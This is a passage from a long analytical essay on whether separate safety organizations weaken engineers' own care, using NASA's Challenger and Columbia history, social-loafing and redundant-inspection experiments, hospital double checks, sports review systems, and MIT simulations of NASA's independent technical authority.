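Giving authority back to line managers would not necessarily reduce the paperwork. Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues (2020), in *How deregulation can become overregulation*, studied the bureaucracy that grows inside companies when governments let them choose how to manage safety. They found that a company can turn simple regulations into a hugely complicated system because of market expectations, a desire for control and people who expand the bureaucracy they run. Dekker co-wrote the paper, so his own research suggests that some causes of paperwork would remain even if safety authority changed hands.

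Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld quote the Columbia board's complaint that NASA had let independent checks erode in favour of detailed processes. The board said these processes produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus, but little effective communication".

According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, NASA's paperwork began to grow well before the Columbia accident. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) draws on her long study of the Challenger launch decision, which included interviews and access to more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. During Apollo, NASA did most of its work in-house, and even senior administrators stayed close to the hardware. In the shuttle years it contracted out far more work and needed a huge new set of rules to coordinate the contractors. Many engineers now had to oversee contractors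 and handle the related paperwork. New controls on government agencies added more paperwork.

Vaughan also found that the group responsible for the shuttle's solid rocket boosters followed every procedure, and that this helped convince its members that their risk assessments were correct even as their doubts grew. This is good evidence for one part of the critics' case, that correct paperwork can make engineers less worried than they should be. But these rules came largely from contracting and government controls, so they would have existed without a separate safety department.

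### Outsiders who know less

Vaughan describes a series of reviews before each launch in which people from outside the booster group had only one job, to find flaws in its analyses. NASA also had internal and external safety panels. Neither the reviews nor the panels stopped the group from gradually accepting damage that it had first treated as a warning.

The group came to accept booster damage in small steps. When a booster came back damaged, the group treated this as an increased risk. Its engineers looked for the cause, found something peculiar to that flight, fixed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next few boosters might come back undamaged. When damage appeared again, the group judged it against the earlier analysis, which had established that boosters could survive some damage.

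Someone outside the group might have noticed the pattern, but the shuttle had 60 million parts and the reviewers had more information about them than they could absorb. They depended on the group's briefings, could challenge only what the group presented, and accepted its conclusions when it defended them with numbers. Vaughan calls the general problem structural secrecy. Distance, specialized language and the volume of information prevent one part of a large organization from seeing what another part is doing, even if nobody hides anything.

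She had earlier described a dilemma for the bodies that regulated safety at NASA. The agency and its contractors had enough autonomy to make it hard for outsiders to discover and investigate hazards. But when a regulator and the organization it oversees depend on each other, the regulator tends to soften its demands. A safety body that gains freedom by becoming independent therefore tends to lose access to information. The Columbia board's remedy deals mainly with freedom. Funding a technical authority from headquarters doesn't keep it informed about what the program's engineers are discussing with one another.

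Vaughan's evidence shows why outsiders miss things, but the case that their ignorance also makes engineers less careful is mostly argument. After several reviews by people who know less than she does, a designer may learn which questions they ask and prepare for those. She may also learn that some of what she knows doesn't count. Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen propose in *When safety science meets the practitioners* that the general knowledge of safety experts can displace the local knowledge of people who work with a particular system. A technician may know that one kind of weld goes wrong in damp weather but have nowhere to record this on a form for failure probabilities. If nobody ever asks for such knowledge, people may stop passing it on. The proposal rests on theories of knowledge and power, and finding out how often this happens would require a study of design offices.

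One remedy is to let the people who do the work help write the rules. *Safety a collective and embedded competency* (2024), an ethnographic study of workplace safety, supports this on the condition that leaders also respond to what those employees tell them. A line manager under schedule pressure could fail to respond as easily as a distant safety department could.

Engineers who feel complete ownership of a machine may still misjudge it. The booster group knew more about the boosters than any reviewer did, yet it persuaded itself to accept the damage. In an article that InsuranceNewsNet republished as *Employees: A Problem to Control or Solution to Harness?*, Dekker acknowledges that experts can take continued success as proof that they have found a risk-free way of working, and that exceptional competence often goes with greater risk-taking.

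Returning safety authority to program managers would do little about the reviewers' ignorance. Top NASA administrators also depended on the booster group's account and accepted it. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how NASA later came to know less because it delegated more. In the 1990s it moved from "oversight" of its main shuttle contractor to "insight", which meant following safety through reviews and metrics while the contractor took responsibility for it. Workforce cuts had also removed many of the NASA employees with enough hands-on experience to oversee a contractor. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld say that many aerospace accidents have followed a move from oversight to insight, although this doesn't establish that the move caused them.

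Safety staff could know more if they joined the work early, had access to the raw data and had enough people to use it. At some NASA centers, one system safety engineer at times had to support the whole center. That person would have missed most of what was happening regardless of who employed them, so we can't infer much from such cases about what a properly staffed independent body would miss.

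### Safety staff whom designers can ignore

Even a well-informed safety engineer may have no influence. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld trace this problem at NASA partly to putting system safety in low-status quality assurance departments. They say colleagues often stigmatized or ignored system safety engineers, and sometimes ostracized them.

A safety department's low standing can be self-reinforcing. If designers don't invite safety analysts to early meetings, the analysts' comments come late, when they are expensive to act on, which gives designers another reason not to invite them. Good engineers notice this and choose other careers, which makes the department even less useful. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA held a teleconference with engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and no system safety engineer took part.

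NASA's history with system safety may explain some of this. After the Apollo fire, the agency hired Jerome Lederer, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, to create a system safety program. Many NASA employees resented the outside oversight that followed the fire, and Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld wonder whether engineers ever fully accepted the new discipline. After Challenger, NASA put its new headquarters safety group in the quality organization instead of in engineering. They think this fix was probably doomed from the start. Safety staff everywhere also face the problem that the more accidents they prevent, the more their colleagues believe they weren't needed.

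Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld draw on the accident inquiries, their own experience with NASA, and communications with its current and former system safety engineers. This is good evidence of how safety engineers saw their position, but safety engineers are also the people most likely to notice a slight and to think that designers should have listened to them more. A stronger test would compare centers that placed system safety in engineering with centers that placed it in quality assurance, and count how often safety analysis changed a design in each group.

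It is less clear that a safety department's low standing makes designers themselves care less about safety. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld warn that a safety function that remains on the organization chart after losing its influence can give a false sense of security. Designers might also take the department's low rank as a sign of how much their employer values safety. But some of the silence at NASA came from fear of ridicule. Members of the team that assessed Columbia's foam damage told the Board that people who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule from peers and managers. The team members were working engineers, and this fear could have kept them quiet with or without a safety department.

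The safety department's low standing also fits poorly with the idea that engineers hand safety over to it. In that account, a designer checks her work less carefully because she expects the safety analyst to catch her mistakes. If she thinks the analyst is a clerk who doesn't understand the work, she has good reason to check the weld herself. The same designer can distrust the department's judgement and still rely on it only if she wants its signature to protect her from blame. An observer could tell these cases apart by asking designers whether they expect the safety department to find a serious flaw in their work, and then looking at how carefully they check it themselves.

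System safety's low standing doesn't give NASA a reason to return safety authority to the programs, which had helped to cause the problem. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld would keep system safety independent of project managers and close to engineering, and would give it a direct link to decision-makers and channels to most parts of the organization. If that worked, designers would get useful criticism early from analysts they respected.

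However, such a department would not remove the problem Dekker worries about and might make it worse, because designers have much more reason to rely on analysts who are well informed and usually right than on ignorant analysts whom nobody respects.

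## Do people take less care when someone else will check their work?

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek (2024) reviews the research in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others join in. They loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when their work duplicates someone else's and when their partner is good at the job. The last two conditions may apply to a designer who sends her analysis to a competent safety department. But people sometimes work harder with others, because they want to look good or think their partner is weak.

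### Two people watching the same machine

Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technische Universität Berlin, tested one kind of shared checking in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several tasks at once, one of which was to cross-check an automated system's decisions. Some did this alone and others shared it with a partner. Among those with partners, one group expected an assessment of only the team's performance, and the other expected feedback on their individual performance.

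People who shared the job and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer of the system's failures. Together, two partners did no better than one person alone. When partners expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, so their teams found more failures.

Lower effort may not fully explain why the pairs did no better than people working alone. Suppose one person alone finds 60 failures out of 100 and each member of a pair finds only 45. If the partners missed failures independently of each other, they would together find about 70. So either partners in the experiment tended to miss the same failures, or people working alone already found nearly all of them, or the experiment was too small to detect the pairs' advantage.

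*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment with the same three conditions and similar results. Participants who shared the monitoring cross-checked less than the others, and expecting individual feedback again made a difference.

This evidence applies most directly to groups such as a launch review board, whose members all see the same briefing and can each assume that someone else has spotted the problem. It applies less directly to a designer and a safety reviewer, who usually work one after the other.

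### First in line and second in line

The objection to separate safety organizations mainly concerns designers, who work first. Cymek studied the first and second positions separately in two experiments with simulated mammograms. Participants searched 320 blurred images for a letter E hidden among Fs and visual noise, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. Only one image in ten contained an E. Some participants believed they were the first or second member of a two-person team, but their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

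In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither partner expected to see the other's results. First inspectors found 50 percent of the targets, second inspectors 46 percent and people working alone 40 percent. These differences were not statistically significant, and all three groups spent about the same time on each image. Together, a first and a second inspector found 71 percent. Combining the results of two people who worked alone would have given about 64 percent, so knowing that someone else would look did not make the teams find fewer targets.

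In the second experiment, with 57 people, first inspectors knew that their partner would see their marks. They spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but if anything, people worked harder when a colleague would see their results. Second inspectors, who saw what looked like the marks of a very reliable partner, spent 7.0 seconds, significantly less than first inspectors.

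Other experiments also found that the first person to check kept up their effort. Cymek describes one in which people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks and other faults. Those who expected a second inspection found as many faults as those who didn't. In a simulated chemical plant that Cymek built with a colleague, first checkers also kept up their effort, but second checkers who saw the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, had people look for errors in a routine task. By Cymek's account, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when following a reliable colleague, but not when following an unreliable one. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a person's place in the sequence can strengthen or obscure accountability.

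The risk therefore lies in checking second. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and half believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the faults. The marks were correct for the first 240 boards, but on the last 80 the robot appeared to miss five faults. On average, students working with the robot found 3.3 of these five faults, and students working alone found 4.2.

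The two groups uncovered about the same area of each board in about the same time. They also gave similar answers when asked whether they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suggest that students with the robot looked without properly taking in what they saw. If so, a company that surveyed its engineers about ownership, or counted their hours of testing, could miss a decline in care.

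Something other than motivation may explain the difference between the groups, though. People often miss things they rarely encounter, and these students had gone 240 boards without seeing an unmarked fault. The statistical evidence is also weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

Safety reviewers are most obviously in the second position. They might become less attentive because the designers are good, and this could happen as easily in an independent office as in one the program pays for. The order can reverse if an organization moves hazard analysis to a safety department, but not if it moves only the final decision on waivers. If the department lists the ways a tank could burst and the designer works from that list, she comes second, much like the students with the robot.

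### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose before the first nurse gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

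Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed some form of check on more than nine in ten of these, but only 36 checks, or 1 percent, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the answer before the second nurse had worked it out. Where policy required a check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a check (odds ratio 0.89), but the plausible range ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

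Nurses also double-checked 416 doses that did not require it, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29 percent lower. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get a more attentive check than one who needs a second signature, or the nurses who ask for optional checks may be more careful. The study was observational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The hospital results fit the critics' complaint that a compulsory check can turn into a ritual, but they provide little evidence about dilution, because we don't know whether the first nurse prepared doses less carefully when a colleague would check them. The policy could have failed to reduce errors simply because the second nurse caught so few. Some simulations support this explanation. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when nurses made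 their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't recognize the error. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, typically carried out only one of the seven parts of the double check.

These failures have ordinary causes as well as psychological ones. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Engineering may have no better evidence for its checks. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, write that high-hazard industries trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

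### Officials who can be overruled

Sport supplies better evidence on experienced professionals whose decisions someone else can overturn. In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls, with a camera system called Hawk-Eye making the final decision. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the ball landed in both sets, so the researchers could count mistakes that nobody challenged.

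Officials did not become less accurate when their calls could be reviewed. On balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even allowing for the uncertainty in that figure, a large decline in accuracy is unlikely.

Hawk-Eye review changed which mistakes officials made. For balls within 20 millimetres of the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Officials seem to have favoured the mistake that was easier to correct, because a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and reversing it may force the umpire into a second argument about whether to replay the point. Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, but calls also shifted within matches after an official had been overruled, which makes it more likely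 that review caused the change.

Evidence from baseball is similar. In 2026 the American major leagues let players challenge an umpire's judgement of whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area in which it counts against the batter. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026. Umpires moved the edge of the zone they enforced towards the automated one, while their consistency mostly continued its earlier trend. After a call was overturned, they adjusted nearby calls for a while, but the change did not reliably last into the next game. The leagues introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time as the review system, so the system may not explain all of the shift.

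A tank designer who has learned which questions her reviewers ask might likewise concentrate on avoiding the mistakes they are most likely to find.

People also adjust to the kind of judge they expect. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write picture captions, with bonuses for the best. Workers who knew that ChatGPT would judge them wrote longer captions in less time than workers with a human judge, but their captions were worse than human-judged captions of the same length. Everyone in the experiment had a judge, so it can't show whether being judged makes work worse. The paper also cites earlier evidence that monitoring beyond a certain point can reduce effort. One proposed reason is that it undermines people's own motivation to do good work. Engineers might then take less care because constant inspection makes the job feel less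 like theirs, which would be a different cause of dilution.

### Why theory supports both sides

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at a nuclear site could make it less secure. The guards might shirk because they expect others to be watching, a single cause might defeat all of them at once, and managers who feel safer might take greater risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find the last two problems in the loss of Challenger. Its boosters had backup O-rings, rubber seals meant to hold if the main ones failed, but when a main seal failed, it caused its backup to fail too. Confidence in the backups also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

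In 2003 Michael Ting, another political scientist, modelled shirking when a superior can give the same task to several government agencies. More agencies can help when none of them shares the superior's goals. But if even one already roughly shares them, adding others may do harm, because each can leave the work to the rest. On this reasoning, whether a second safety body helps depends on whose work it duplicates. A program manager under schedule pressure may not want what the public wants, which is a reason to add an independent decision maker. A designer who already cares whether her tank holds is more like the agency that shares its superior's goals, so an office that repeats her analysis could weaken her effort.

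Economists have also explained why leaving safety with the program may be a mistake. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who has two tasks, only one of which her employer can measure well. The more the employer rewards the measured task, the more effort she takes away from the other. A launch date is easy to measure, but the chance that a tank will burst is not, so a program manager with a large bonus for launching on time has a reason to give more attention to the schedule and less to the tank, even if she is honest and cares about safety. The employer can make the bonus smaller, or give the task that is hard to measure to someone who earns nothing extra for meeting the schedule.

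The second remedy leaves the employer with a safety specialist whose work is also hard to measure. As Rae and Provan argued, organizations then tend to accept evidence of safety work instead of safety itself.

In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different argument for dividing the work. Suppose one person has to find the reasons both for flying the tank and for replacing it, and her reward depends on the decision. If she finds a good argument on each side, they may cancel out and leave the decision as if she had found nothing, so after finding one she has less reason to look for the other. Two advocates, each rewarded for making one side's case, don't have this problem. Their model suits a hearing in which the program argues for a waiver, safety engineers argue against it and someone else rules. An authority that both argues and rules is a different arrangement, and it might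 refuse too many waivers if it is blamed for accidents but not for delays.

These theories are compatible. The case for separation is strongest when schedule pressure gives managers a reason to accept a risk, and the danger of shirking is greatest when two groups do the same technical work.

### How much slackening would cancel the gain?

A checker can make engineers less careful and still make the product safer, as long as the checker finds enough of the errors they miss. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate this.

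Suppose engineers catch and fix 90 percent of the faults in their design, so 10 percent escape. A new checker then finds half of the faults they miss. If the engineers stay as careful as before, only 5 percent escape. If they take less care and catch only 80 percent, the checker finds half of the remaining 20 percent, and 10 percent escape, as many as without the checker. If the checker finds only 20 percent of the faults the engineers miss, the benefit disappears once the engineers catch only 87.5 percent themselves.

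As before, let *c* be the share of faults that engineers find, and let *q* be the share of the remaining faults that the checker finds. Without a checker, 1 − *c* escape. With a checker, if the engineers' share changes to *c*′, the share that escapes is (1 − *c*′)(1 − *q*). Setting the two equal and solving for *c*′ gives the break-even point:

*c*′ = 1 − (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*)

Below this value, the organization is less safe than it was without the checker. When *q* is at least as large as *c*, the break-even point is zero or lower, so no amount of slackening could make the organization less safe.

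In Cymek's first experiment, people working alone found only 40 percent of the targets, and second inspectors found about 42 percent of those the first inspectors had missed, so a second inspector was almost certain to help. When engineers already find 90 percent of problems, a checker can add much less, and a modest loss of care by the engineers could cancel the benefit. With the weaker checker, if the engineers' detection rate falls by just over 2.5 percentage points, the two together find fewer problems than the engineers would have found alone. Experiments with about 20 people in each group could easily miss a change that small.

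*q* is lower when the checker shares the engineers' blind spots. Suppose a company tests its checker by planting faults in a design at random, and she finds half. The faults that real engineers miss are not random. If 60 percent of them come from an assumption the checker shares, such as trust in the same computer model, she will find none of those and half of the remaining 40 percent. Her real *q* is then 20 percent, so the break-even point rises from 80 to 87.5 percent. To raise *q*, the company would do better to hire someone with different training or let its current checker run her own tests than to add another reviewer who reads the same report.

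An independent authority that takes over waivers but does not look for faults can make up for engineers finding fewer faults only by wrongly waiving fewer of those they find. Suppose engineers find 90 percent of faults and the program wrongly waives 10 percent of those. The program then fixes 90 × 0.90, or 81 percent of all faults. If the authority would wrongly waive only 2 percent, engineers would need to find 81 ÷ 0.98, or about 83 percent, for the same share to be fixed.

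| Change | Faults that escape before | Faults that escape after, with no slackening | Engineers' detection at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a checker who finds 50% of missed faults | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| Add a checker who finds 20% of missed faults | 10% | 8% | 87.5% |
| Move waivers, cutting wrong ones from 10% to 2% | 19% | about 12% | about 83% |

The authority doesn't add an especially large safety margin, but engineers have less reason to offset it by taking less care, because an authority that only rules on waivers doesn't search for faults on their behalf. A designer might even report more problems if she expects the authority to take a bad test result more seriously than her manager did.

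None of this accounts for the harm false alarms can do. In Cymek's first experiment, teams marked an average of 3 harmless spots as targets, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. In engineering, a false alarm can lead to months of redesign, which can introduce new faults.

### From an hour at a screen to years on one system

Most people in the checking experiments worked for an hour or two on a task they had just learned, often with a stranger. An engineer may spend ten years with the same system and the same reviewers. In that time, she may come to trust the reviewers so completely that she stops checking her own work. Or she may discover how much they miss, as the second checkers in some experiments did with an unreliable partner, and keep checking for herself.

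Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that the circuit-board researchers expect larger losses in real factories, because people in a laboratory know someone is watching and motivation may drop further over long, routine shifts with little feedback. The researchers also want tests with skilled workers. Their prediction seems fair for a production line, but design work is less monotonous, and an engineer's name usually appears on her drawings. On a large system, however, hundreds of people may have shaped the part that fails, which makes individual contributions harder to identify and loafing more likely.

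A larger difference is that the experimenters decided what everyone should look at, and participants chose only how carefully to search each image. A designer also has to decide which questions to ask, such as what a burst tank would do to the wiring beside it. The experiments didn't require anyone to come up with such questions, so the time spent per image cannot show whether designers stop asking them when someone else will check their work.

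An hour-long experiment also cannot detect the loss of knowledge that comes from handing work over for years. The nearest evidence is in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which reports interviews with people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code largely by themselves. One participant began by examining the system's work but later decided, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another felt that the work went faster but that their own coding skills were getting rusty. These people had handed over the task itself and kept the checking, whereas a designer who hands over hazard analysis still does the design work, so she may lose less. But she could still forget how to analyse a failure, even if a reviewer found every fault in her current design.

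## What happened when NASA set up an independent technical authority?

NASA had a plan for an independent technical authority by March 2005, two years after the loss of Columbia, and was already changing it by August. The first version had little time to affect how carefully engineers worked. However, there is a fairly detailed record of how NASA designed the authority and why it changed the plan, and researchers at MIT simulated how the authority might fail.

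NASA readily accepted the idea of an independent technical authority. In January 2004 a NASA team led by Al Diaz, a field center director, agreed that the agency's safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. Two months later, NASA (2004) accepted the Columbia board's findings and listed the new authority among the tasks of the headquarters safety office. In May, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004), the agency's chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out the details. NASA eventually gave the authority to the Chief Engineer, which put it in engineering rather than in a safety department.

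NASA moved faster on a separate body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which brings in experts to test and analyse problems independently of the programs. It handled 49 requests in six months, at least two of them from anonymous tipsters. Apparently, these tipsters felt responsible for reporting problems but did not feel safe giving their names.

### Warrants and trusted agents

The Chief Engineer delegated authority over technical requirements to named experts through warrants, which belonged to the person and not the position. Some warrant holders covered a system. The shuttle program had one each for the orbiter, the propulsion systems and ground operations, and the space station had one too. Others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. NASA paid for their work from a pool of money at headquarters, and its policy barred them from reporting to a program manager.

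A warrant holder had as much authority as the program manager, but only on human safety. If the two disagreed, they could take the matter to headquarters. So if the tank that burst at 1.4 had been part of the orbiter, the orbiter's warrant holder would have ruled on the waiver, probably after consulting an expert on pressure vessels. If a burst could have ruined only an experiment, the program manager could probably have accepted the tank herself.

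Warrant holders also had to ensure that somebody analysed risks, failures and hazards, and that the results went into the technical requirements. For much of this analysis they relied on "trusted agents", engineers around the agency who collected and analysed data for them. A trusted agent charged time to the headquarters pool when working for a warrant holder and otherwise worked on an ordinary project.

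NASA regarded the technical authority as a first look at human safety from within engineering. The safety organizations kept their existing jobs and provided a second, independent look at whether programs complied.

This arrangement gave designers less reason to become careless than a separate hazard analysis department would have. A tank designer would still have had to work out how her tank could fail, and the trusted agent asking about it might have been a colleague who knew the weld. But that colleague might also have been working to the same launch date.

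### Two hundred simulated runs

NASA asked a group at MIT to help assess the new authority. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the resulting simulation, a system dynamics model. Models of this kind simulate how quantities such as schedule pressure, safety staffing and risk raise or lower one another over time. The Chief Engineer's office, which ran the authority, paid for part of the research.

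In an earlier version of the model, the group had added an independent authority and found that risk fell. But the researchers had represented the authority by improving reporting and safety reviews and giving safety decision-makers more power. Risk fell because they had assumed the authority would bring these benefits.

For the new study they went through NASA's plan and asked how the authority could fail. They identified four general kinds of risk, which the tank can illustrate:

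- The authority approves something unsafe, such as a tank that later bursts in flight.
- It forbids something safe, such as a tank whose missing margin covers a load it will never bear. Too many refusals of this kind would also cost the authority support.
- It takes so long to decide that the program has already built around the tank.
- It decides correctly, but nobody changes the tank.

The researchers considered how each office involved in safety decisions could fail in its duties, and identified about 250 specific risks. For example, the Chief Engineer was responsible for technical standards. Somebody could fail to write a standard, write an inadequate one, let outside pressure weaken it or forget to update it. The researchers thought most of the risks were important and hard to dismiss. About three-quarters corresponded to something in the simulation, which helped the group decide which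 ones NASA should watch most closely.

They then ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the settings that described the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority succeeded. It quickly became effective and credible, then declined slowly as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. It eventually levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time. In the other runs, the authority's effectiveness and credibility rose quickly and then collapsed, risk climbed, and serious incidents and accidents became frequent.

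The share of successful runs depends on the settings the researchers started from and on their choice to vary them by 30 percent, so we can't read it as a three-in-four chance that an independent authority will work. If the starting settings had included fewer staff, more runs would presumably have collapsed. The runs also covered 1,000 simulated months, or more than 80 years, although NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010.

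In 2005 the group described a serious incident or accident at around month 850 of the successful runs and attributed it to the aging of the shuttle and its facilities. But Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, write that they inserted an accident near the end of the runs, so the late accident doesn't show that even a good authority must eventually fail.

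The collapse is more informative because it shows how an authority could fail even if its members were competent and independent. Trusted agents already had project work to do. When more problems needed investigating, they could at first work faster, but beyond a certain point they cut corners, their fixes became less effective, and more problems followed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 new problems arrive each month and the authority's staff can investigate 20 carefully. Careful work solves 90 percent of those for good, so 2 of the 20 come back. With the new ones, that makes 18 a month, which is within the staff's capacity. If a bad month then leaves a backlog and the staff start to rush, they get through 25 problems a month but solve only 60 percent for good, so 10 come back. With the 16 new ones, that makes 26, and the backlog grows by one each month. Careful work would have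 reduced it by two a month.

In the simulated collapse, accidents eventually brought more money for safety analysis, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it. Its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying, even though the authority was meant to stop the program from excusing its own failures.

In the simulation, waivers piled up only after risk was already rising fast, so they gave little early warning. The number of problems under investigation rose with risk and was a better signal. Dulac and colleagues also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, because people inside an organization know which jobs carry prestige. They saw the overload as a reason to spread technical decisions among more people. Critics of separation might welcome that advice for a different reason, since an engineer who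 makes some of the decisions is less likely to think of safety as another department's job.

Another weakness the researchers found was that NASA had protected warrant holders from the programs' budgets and schedules, but not the trusted agents who supplied their information. The authority also depended heavily on analyses by safety staff outside it, at NASA and its contractors. This is a flaw in its independence, but it may be an advantage for engineers' ownership of safety, because much of the analysis stayed with people close to the projects.

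The simulation does not test whether a separate authority makes line engineers less careful. The group's list of key variables includes how much risk engineers perceive, how much they fear reporting problems, what share of problems they report, and how motivated the system safety staff are. It does not include how carefully designers check their own work or how responsible they feel for it.

In the model, complacency comes from a run of safe flights, which any effective safety measure could produce, including one run by the designers themselves. The critics claim that engineers take less care because someone else has the authority, which could happen before any successful flight. Because the model leaves out this effect, the 75 percent figure may be too optimistic, and it can't be used to answer the critics.

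In 2007 Dulac and colleagues reported on a second model, this time of a program developing new spacecraft, which they built using interviews with 44 NASA employees. When they gave the safety organization strong influence over decisions in the model, safety improved greatly while cost and schedule got slightly worse. When they made managers enforce the schedule very aggressively, completion time changed by less than 2 percent, but safety became much worse. Giving safety work higher priority even lowered costs, because good safety advice early in design reduced later rework.

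These results support the case for protecting safety decisions from schedule pressure, although they too depend on the researchers' assumptions. The second model includes engineers' effort, and burnout from delays and pressure reduces the quality of their work, so it can represent mistakes caused by exhaustion. Mistakes that a designer makes because she expects the safety department to catch them are a different problem and would need a different remedy.

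### Before the shuttle flew again

While NASA was setting up the authority, the Return to Flight Task Group was checking the agency's progress on the 15 recommendations that the Columbia board wanted met before the next launch. The panel concluded that NASA had met the intent of 12. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven panel members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) added their own observations about how the agency worked.

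They describe a widespread attitude that a "best effort" was an adequate substitute for meeting a technical requirement. People often left requirements unwritten so that nobody could fail to meet them. At a review in February 2005, a senior program manager said that items didn't have to be certified to fly and that waivers were available if necessary. Nobody objected, although more senior people were present.

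Crippen and his colleagues blamed NASA's leaders for this, although taken alone it might look like the weak ownership that critics of separation expect. They believed much of the workforce understood what safe spaceflight required. Managers kept setting launch dates a few months ahead and then postponing them, and the shuttle stayed on the ground for more than two years. Engineers said they would have chosen different solutions if they had known how long they had. For example, the program dealt with ice on one tank by fitting a simple "drip lip" instead of a heater, then had to bring the shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater. The engineers in these examples seem to have cared about the work but had too little time to do it well.

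The panel members also noticed a way around waivers. Critics had repeatedly told the shuttle program that it had too many, and it had become reluctant to add more. The external tank project proposed to list gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", partly because it thought this would make waivers unnecessary. If a program records a shortfall under another name, or never writes the requirement down, an authority that rules on waivers may have no request to refuse. The power to set requirements and see raw test results would protect better than the power to refuse waivers alone.

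The Engineering and Safety Center also had trouble being heard. NASA was developing more than 20 computer models to assess the risks of flight, and the center's head, Ralph Roe, formally asked for a pause to evaluate them. According to Crippen and colleagues, the request was ignored, though the center and others later reviewed the models to a limited extent. NASA was encouraging everyone to speak up, but the panel members wrote that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening." They thought rank and strong personalities still often settled important questions.

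They placed some hope in what NASA called "technical conscience", by which they meant individual accountability. An engineer who feels answerable for the tank may keep testing even after her manager says she has done her best. But they thought this would work only if good and bad work had consequences, and they had not seen NASA's leaders hold people to account.

All seven wrote before Discovery flew in July 2005, when the technical authority was still new, so their observations are better evidence of the conditions it started in than of its effects. Even after the reorganization, pieces of foam broke off Discovery's tank during launch, and NASA grounded the fleet again.

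There were more hopeful signs during Discovery's mission. At a NASA risk conference that December, SpaceNews reported, orbiter project manager Steve Poulos said engineers had spent days studying two pieces of filler that stuck out between the tiles on the shuttle's underside. At least 20 people had spoken up. Before Columbia, he said, most would have considered the filler a non-issue.

At the same conference Sharon Thomas, a technical assistant in the space station program, told managers that NASA's improvements had not necessarily reached people below management. She saw "no buy-in at the grassroots level" and suggested that staff there might not have been able to take part. This is one of the few direct comments from the period on whether ordinary staff felt the reforms were theirs. But she was speaking about changes to risk management in general, and one person's view doesn't show how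 engineers felt about warrant holders. NASA could have addressed the problem she suggested by letting staff help shape the changes, without giving up the authority's independence.

The engineers who examined the filler had just lost seven colleagues, and Discovery was the first shuttle to fly since, so they would probably have paid close attention however NASA had organized safety authority.

### From warrant holders to the field centers

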